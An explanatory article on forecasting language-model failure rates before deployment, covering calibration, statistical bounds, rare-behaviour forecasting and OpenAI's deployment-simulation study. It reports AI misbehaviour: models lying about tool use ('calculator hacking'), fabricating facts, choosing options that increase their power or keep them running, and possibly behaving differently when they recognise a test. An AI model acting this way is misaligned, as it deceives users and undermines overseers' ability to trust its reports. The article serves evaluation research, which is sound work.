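# Predicting the reliability of language models before deployment: how well confidence metrics match actual error rates

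## What it means to predict a model's reliability

Predicting the reliability of a language model means estimating, before people depend on it, how often it will fail and on which inputs. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Language models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and firms also use them to answer customers, search documents and operate other software. Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. The practice of checking stated probabilities against outcomes comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950. Safety engineers developed the practice of tying a claim about failure to stated conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice in aviation, nuclear power and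 car manufacture.

An airline might want a language model to answer written questions about fares and refunds without an employee checking the replies first. Mistakes in this kind of service have already cost firms money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was. A support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, made a similar mistake in April 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it told a developer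 that each subscription was limited to one device. No such limit existed, but the claim had spread on Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users.

### Two forecasts

The airline needs the model's failure rate, meaning the share of all customer messages that will get a failing reply. It uses this rate to decide whether to launch the service and how much money to set aside for complaints. It also needs the chance of failure on each message to decide whether to send the model's reply or have an employee take over.

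Knowing a model's overall failure rate is not enough to work out its chance of failing on a particular message. Suppose an airline receives 10,000 messages a month and the model fails on 400 of them, a rate of 4%. If 350 of those failures are among the 500 messages about bereavement fares, the airline can send that topic to its staff, leaving 50 failures in 9,500 messages, or about 0.5%. If the failures are instead spread evenly across topics and writing styles, removing any 500 messages removes only about 20 failures, and the rate stays at 4%. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One system's failures vary with how winding the road is and another's with the fog, while for two of the six neither feature helps much in predicting failure. The paper's most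 extreme example is a program that sends every customer complaint to a wrong department, so its accuracy is zero but it is perfectly predictable. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. If an agent completes nine tasks in ten and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong, they think it could still help a person with their work but should not run unsupervised.

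The reverse inference also fails, because even if the airline knew the exact chance of failure for every possible message, it could calculate its failure rate only if it also knew how often each message arrives. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a firm's questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the weighted average would be about 87% correct answers. A firm with the opposite mix would get about 59%. Because the same model can have such different failure rates at different firms, Zhao treats reliability as a property of a model together with its users. Even knowing the operational profile isn't enough if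 the airline has only a score that may rank messages correctly by risk but whose values aren't probabilities, since averaging those values wouldn't give a failure rate.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The software usually picks at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token.

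Suppose a reply so far reads "You can apply for the reduced fare within", and the model assigns 55% to "90", 30% to "30" and the remainder to other tokens. Of 100 replies that reach this point, about 55 will continue with "90". This token probability reflects what the model learned from its training data about how similar text tends to continue. The airline's actual policy affects it only to the extent that the training data or the prompt contained that policy. Wording also affects it. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, yet each requires different next-token predictions. A sentence may therefore have a low probability only because there were many good ways to word the same answer.

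Many current models generate long reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide it from the user. The answer's tokens depend on this reasoning, so if an early mistake puts a wrong figure in it, the model can copy that figure into its answer with a token probability close to 100%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the reasoning is partly random and can be unsound even when the final answer is right.

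Models also use tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. Failures can therefore begin outside the model. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no component has visibly broken.

### Confidence before and after the answer

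A confidence score is any number meant to be higher when a particular answer is more likely to be correct. It can come from token probabilities, the model's internal activity, a percentage the model writes, a comparison of several answers to the same question, or a separate program trained on past results. For all of these methods, it matters when the score becomes available.

In-advance confidence is an estimate of success made before the model attempts the task. The airline could use it to send a message straight to an employee without generating a reply it would discard. After-the-fact confidence is an estimate of correctness made once an answer exists, and the airline could use it to hold back a drafted reply. Zhou and colleagues consider the second estimate easier to make because there is an answer to inspect. But it requires a full run of the model every time, and if the system also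 issues refunds, it may have issued one before anyone checks the score.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they answered questions. Each model first saw only the question and was told to give a percentage for its chance of solving it, but not to attempt it. It answered in a separate step, then saw the question and its answer together and gave a second percentage. On mathematics questions, Claude's first percentages were no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A random right answer had a higher percentage than a random wrong one 50% of the time, compared with 79% for the percentages given after answering.

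In Kale's tests, the confidence score taken after the model answered was usually better than the one taken in advance, with exceptions. For GPT-5.4 on trivia, the average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed. For Claude on logic puzzles, the gap grew from 34 percentage points in advance to 47 once the prompt included its own answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

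Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it has no discrimination because right and wrong answers get the same score. A deployer who releases only answers that meet a confidence threshold would therefore release all of them or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this is true of any constant score equal to the overall accuracy. Now suppose the model instead gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. A threshold between the two values separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but 98% is useless as a probability because every answer with that score is wrong.

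The airline wants both properties. Discrimination lets it hold back the bad replies while releasing most of the good ones. Calibration lets it estimate how many of the released replies are right. If the scores are calibrated and it sends only replies marked 95% or higher, on average at least 95% of them will be right.

A score that always equals the model's overall accuracy has low calibration error but cannot separate answers by accuracy, and some real scores are nearly this uninformative. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several ways of scoring answers. Two of them only prompt a model to judge an answer or rate its own, and both had low calibration error because their scores clustered near the overall accuracy. A purpose-built scoring component had a larger calibration error but separated answers by accuracy better than any other method.

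*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that three signals would differ in calibration: the model's stated confidence, its internal activity and the agreement between its repeated answers. Their calibration errors were between 3.6 and 4.3 percentage points, too close to tell apart, but agreement sorted answers into more and less accurate groups more than twice as well as stated confidence did. The calibration comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal. Still, a buyer who looked only at calibration error would have had no reason to prefer any of the three.

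Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, discrimination had not improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

### What counts as correct

Every figure so far depends on a grader, which marks each answer right or wrong. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a panel of people or another language model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability only relative to a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring process.

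The Air Canada case depended on such a definition. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. A grader who agreed with the airline might have marked the reply as acceptable. The tribunal treated it as an error because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

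A firm therefore has to define failure before it can count failures. In Zhao's example of a billing-support model, the firm must decide whether handing a customer over to an employee counts as success and how to classify conversations the customer abandons. It must also decide how serious a mistake must be to count, since an awkward phrase and the disclosure of someone's account details should hardly be counted together. The definition can change which model looks better. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored 9,000 replies per model under three definitions of failure. The first counted only harmful replies, the second added replies that did not refuse, and the third added gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of replies. Another, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1% of replies, so the ratio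 between the two models' failure rates depended on the definition.

Graders also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, these mistakes can obscure the true failure rate. If the airline's true failure rate is again 4%, and its grader misses a quarter of the failures and wrongly fails 2% of the good replies, the measured rate is 4.9%. That is close to the true rate, but about two in five of the recorded failures are good replies. A confidence score checked against those labels would be penalized for correctly rating those replies as good. Something similar happened with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A model that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the models' measured calibration improved markedly.

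### Why both forecasts are hard

Good models rarely fail in tests, so there are few failures from which to estimate a rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on templates for school mathematics problems, at an evaluation size of one million. On one template, a small OpenAI model failed 0.025% of the time and a Qwen model 0.061%, more than twice as often, yet a test of 1,000 questions would most likely have shown no failures for either. Test makers also tend to favour hard or suspicious cases because they want to find faults, so the number they find is a poor guide to how often customers will meet one. Test results may also no longer apply once conditions change, for example when a storm cancels flights and the mix of messages shifts overnight, or when the provider updates the model.

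Results vary between runs even when everything is held fixed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and agents still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. A confidence score may also respond to something other than correctness, such as how familiar a phrase is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, found that the model's confidence signal was saturated and could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the answers didn't help users tell them apart either, and none of the lightweight remedies tested that relied on a single answer recovered a useful signal.

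## From test results to a failure rate in use

Suppose the airline runs its model on 1,000 messages picked at random from last year's inbox, and 40 of the replies fail, a rate of 4%. But the airline wants the rate for all the messages it will receive, and a different random 1,000 might have produced 33 failures or 48. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate that allows for this random variation.

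Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard calculation for language model tests. It treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a share p of n replies fails, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For 40 failures in 1,000 replies, the interval runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true failure rate.

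This formula is unreliable when there are few failures. With none, the standard error is zero, so 20 good replies would imply that the model never fails. The airline can instead use the binomial distribution directly. A model that fails with probability p on each message has probability (1 − p)^n of handling n independent messages without a failure. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the model would therefore handle all 300 correctly less than 5% of the time, so 300 messages without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1%.

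The general rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that the upper bound is about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the airline needs about 300,000 failure-free tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.74/n, so the airline would then need about 474,000 tests in total.

A clean test is also weak evidence that the clean run will continue. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. This observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t, or even odds of lasting as long again. If the airline applies this formula to messages instead of hours, a model that has passed 300 tests without a failure has about a 3% chance of getting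 through a month of 10,000 messages without one.

### How many failures a firm can accept

The number of tests a firm needs depends on the failure rate it can tolerate. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a failure budget for each use of a model, meaning a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as three failures, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as a half. The last column below applies the rule of three to each budget, counting every failure once regardless of severity.

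| Use | Examples | Budget per 1,000 requests | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 | 3,000 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service, claims assistance | 5 | 600 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20 | 150 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100 | 30 |

If every failure in a credit service were critical, its budget would allow only one failure in 3,000 requests, and the firm would need 9,000 tests without a failure. One independent researcher proposed these budgets, which Bajaj relates to financial regulation and the EU's AI Act. The paper's worked example contains an error. In it, a credit service handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical failure and one high-severity failure. By the paper's formula, the service has used 5% of its budget, but the table gives 50%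 and marks the service with a warning.

A budget also counts only the failures that someone notices. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented incidents, and in 19 of them no monitoring alert had fired. People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or user complaints.

### Why the real uncertainty is wider

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but test questions often come in related groups. Suppose the airline writes ten questions about each of 30 policies. If the model gets either all ten or none of the ten right for each policy, the airline has 30 independent results instead of 300, and a test with no errors puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. Miller calculated standard errors with and without an adjustment for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was about three times as large.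 Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, about a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same precision. On RACE, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

Running the same questions again reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The sampling noise can be considerable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing such tests, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than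 two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour under test.

Testers can also calculate an interval for the wrong quantity. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report*, an overview of their work, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The airline needs generalized accuracy. Intervals for it are wider because they account for the other questions the test could have contained. A test can therefore show a significant difference between two models' benchmark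 accuracy without showing one between their generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. If its assumptions hold, this model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, and its difficulty estimates can help testers find faulty questions.

Faulty questions and unreliable graders matter most when the target failure rate is low. If a grader misses a quarter of all failures, 300 clean results support an upper bound of 1.3% instead of 1%. False alarms distort the results more. Suppose a grader wrongly fails one good reply in 1,000. In 300,000 tests, it would record about 300 false failures, while a model that fails once in 100,000 messages would produce only about three real ones. Someone would have to recheck every recorded failure before the airline could make any claim about a rate that low.

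Choosing the best of several models by their test results also tends to make the chosen model look more reliable than it is. Suppose the airline tests 20 models that each fail on 1% of messages, and gives each its own 300 test messages. The chance that at least one model has no failures is 63%. If the airline picks that model and applies the rule of three, it will report an upper bound of 1% for a model that was just lucky. To keep the overall chance of such an error at 5%, it would have to double the bound to about 2%. It could instead test the chosen model again on new messages. The same problem arises when a firm tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best score.

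If the airline only wants to know which of two models is better, it can get a more precise answer by giving both the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference in scores on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and this shared difficulty then cancels out. By his formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. The paper's worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic slip.

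### The limit that software engineers found

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the failure rates demanded of the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the most frequently quoted target was the one for civil aircraft, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They did not consider it excessive, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

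In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and repairing faults does not overcome this limit. Littlewood and Strigini give test records for a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each one improves the system less.

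A developer's good record is also only weak evidence that its next product will be reliable. If its last five products all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 6 in 7 chance that the next one will. Even that estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones.

Later readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They denied setting one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out.

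This limit applies only partly to language models. Flight control software processes ten or more inputs every second, so even a modest target per hour requires a tiny failure rate per input. A support chatbot has a target per message, and its owner can test many messages at once. Butler and Finelli noted this exception. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same reliability target would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. For the airline, 300,000 tests equal 30 months of messages, but the model can answer them much faster than customers would send them.

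Grading those replies is harder. A program can check school mathematics against known answers, which made test runs of a million feasible in the mathematics study described earlier. If an employee needs one minute to judge each customer service reply, 300,000 replies take 5,000 hours. Butler and Finelli warned that judging an output often takes much longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, so more of the doubt concerned the software that runs the tests and the method used to judge the answers.

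The calculations also assume that the chance of failure stays constant from one input to the next and that one failure does not cause another. Both assumptions are often false for language models. A model bases its later replies on the conversation so far, so an early mistake can lead to others. A provider can change the model from one day to the next. Adding an instruction to the prompt to fix a problem can also affect replies on unrelated topics. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that a firm should retest whatever a change to the model, prompt or tools may affect.

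### Two models with the same average

Butler and Finelli's model of software failure attributes randomness to the stream of inputs, because a program in a given state either handles an input correctly or doesn't. A language model, however, can answer the same message correctly one time and incorrectly another. Two models with the same average score can therefore behave very differently.

Suppose an erratic model succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while a consistent model always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. A test that runs each task once has the same expected score for both, and the interval around the score does not reveal the difference. If eight customers ask for the same task, the erratic model serves all eight correctly with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The consistent model does so with probability 0.9, because it succeeds every time on a task it can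 do.

Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. To calculate it for a whole test, they raise each task's success probability to the power k and average the results. It does not apply to a series of unrelated requests. If the eight customers each request a different task, chosen at random, both models have a 43% chance of serving everyone correctly.

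The two models also need different remedies. The airline can use the consistent model's test failures to decide which tasks to give to its staff. A list of the erratic model's failed tasks is of little use, because the model would solve 90% of them on a second try. Retrying helps with this model if the airline can detect the failure. The airline can tell the models apart by running every task twice, because the erratic model gets different results on 18% of tasks on average, and the consistent model on none.

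NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real results. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question than their results on the logic problems, but varied more from question to question.

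Pan and colleagues count an agent's attempt as successful only if it also leaves the right records and has no harmful side effects. An agent that gives the customer the right answer but issues the refund twice would fail by this standard.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a test records only whether each reply failed, it can't distinguish a query with a 1% chance of failure from one with almost none when both happen to get good replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular kind of bad output. When a model receives many queries, much of the danger comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high the top probabilities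 would rise as the number of queries grew.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues first estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test. They can sample many replies to each query and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability of one specific bad reply from its token probabilities. They then convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They model the highest scores with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They assume a common distribution called the Gumbel, for which the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

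Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst query is about 5% in 10,000 queries and 13% in 100,000.

The main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. Anthropic has since replaced all these models.

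The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts about 90,000 queries made from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have missed by factors in the thousands on average. The new method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

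Small probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is too rough for the airline to budget for complaints, but a developer could still use the forecast to tell that a failure absent from the test is likely to appear in use.

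Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but misses harmful replies that are worded differently. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted any that contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would have a more than 50% chance of producing the keyword. A separate experiment tested whether instructions from a business could lead a model to choose answers that increased its own power or kept it running. The forecasting method's average error there was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the model only had to choose between two written options, so its choices may not match what it would do when free to act.

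The method can fail if the small test contains none of the unusual queries that dominate at a larger scale. Because each forecast rests on ten queries, a few chance results can also change the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail.

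### Whether the tests resemble real use

All of these calculations depend on the test messages resembling the ones customers will send. The airline described earlier receives 10,000 messages a month, and 350 of its 400 failures occur among the 500 messages about bereavement fares. If its test leaves out that topic, the failure rate on the remaining messages is about 0.5%, and 300 tests have a one in five chance of showing no failures. If that happened, the airline would report an upper bound of 1% when the true rate is 4%. Running 30,000 tests of the same kind would give a narrow interval of about 0.4% to 0.6%, still far below the true rate.

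Littlewood and Strigini also required that test cases for classical software be statistically representative of the inputs in use. They reported that some industrial teams had achieved this and later confirmed their predictions in operation, but wrote that they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

The airline can test each topic separately and weight the results by each topic's share of real messages. This corrects for a wrong mix of topics in the test set, provided the set covers every topic and the airline knows the shares. Each topic then needs its own sample, so bounding the failure rate at 1% for each of 20 topics takes about 6,000 failure-free tests in total. The airline can also replay past customer messages, although a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with customers.

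## Simulating a deployment before release

In deployment simulation, a chatbot developer takes conversations people had with its previous model, replays them with an unreleased model, and counts how often the new replies go wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

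### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers add to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for an automated grader, freeze them, and count the replies the grader flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how close the forecast was.

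If the airline replayed 10,000 old messages with a new model and its graders flagged 300 replies, it would forecast a 3% failure rate.

The new model writes only the last reply in each replayed conversation, so the simulation can't show how a customer would respond to that reply or how an early mistake by the model would affect its later replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement.

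Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any mistakes they make both times. A forecast can therefore match the measured rate exactly even when both are wrong.

### What OpenAI forecast

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results. None measures whether ordinary answers are correct. The closest is "fabricated facts", which applies when a model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A reply with the wrong refund deadline would not count as fabricated if the model's reasoning contained the same error.

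OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, describes the procedure as applicable to any property of a model in use. The airline could therefore write graders that check replies against its own policies. But it could not assume that its forecasts would be as accurate as OpenAI's, which concerned much rarer events. The most common misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 occurred in about 0.3% of replies, whereas the airline's failure rate was 4%.

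The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 served as the starting point, so there are forecasts only for the other three. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and fixed those for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes. They left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so a customer service bot like the airline's would fall outside the sample.

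### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

Some of these misbehaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so a forecast that ranks them roughly by frequency will correlate strongly with the outcomes even if it misses every change between models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

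Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test that covers nine kinds of harmful content and uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed the test, so the results indicated neither an increase nor a decrease.

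For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times, both close to chance. A developer cannot tell before release which forecasts are in the more reliable group, because the factor of 1.5 refers to the change measured after release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### Forecasting no change

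The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. A developer that already monitors its traffic can make this forecast without extra work. Before seeing the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered their planned analysis and the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this forecast. The results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time.

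For this test, the researchers scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of flagged replies they later observed. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
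| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased. These two results nearly cancel out in the average score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

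In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents the action as a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been too low by a factor of about three.

Simulation did better where behaviour had changed more. Its estimates were closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates moved by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Replaying conversations introduces errors, and when behaviour has changed little, these can exceed the change the developer is trying to predict.

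The old rates also can't reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies. Running the audit before release would therefore have alerted OpenAI to the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that no new misbehaviour occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. They assume that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. Its one discovery, calculator hacking, is limited evidence for that assumption because the behaviour was fairly common.

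In March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers filed simulation-based forecasts that turned out better than those from the Challenging Prompts, but not significantly (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts in April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. These did much better against the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, they found an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they do not treat this result as confirmatory. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts that had favoured the simulation over the no-change forecast.

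### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on replays of two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was in use and one that people later had with GPT-5.4.

Suppose the model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies on the older conversations, 20 times on the newer ones and 60 times in live use. The first two figures come from the same model in the same environment, so the change in traffic accounts for a factor of two. The last two come from the same model and the same period, so the environment accounts for a factor of three. Together, they make the forecast too low by a factor of six. If one error raised the forecast and the other lowered it, they would partly cancel out.

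The environment caused most of the largest errors in the study, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since replaced that software.

Before trusting a forecast, the airline could run the same check by replaying last month's messages with the model already in service and comparing the simulated failures with the recorded ones. A large gap would mean that the simulation is wrong even for a model whose failure rate the airline knows.

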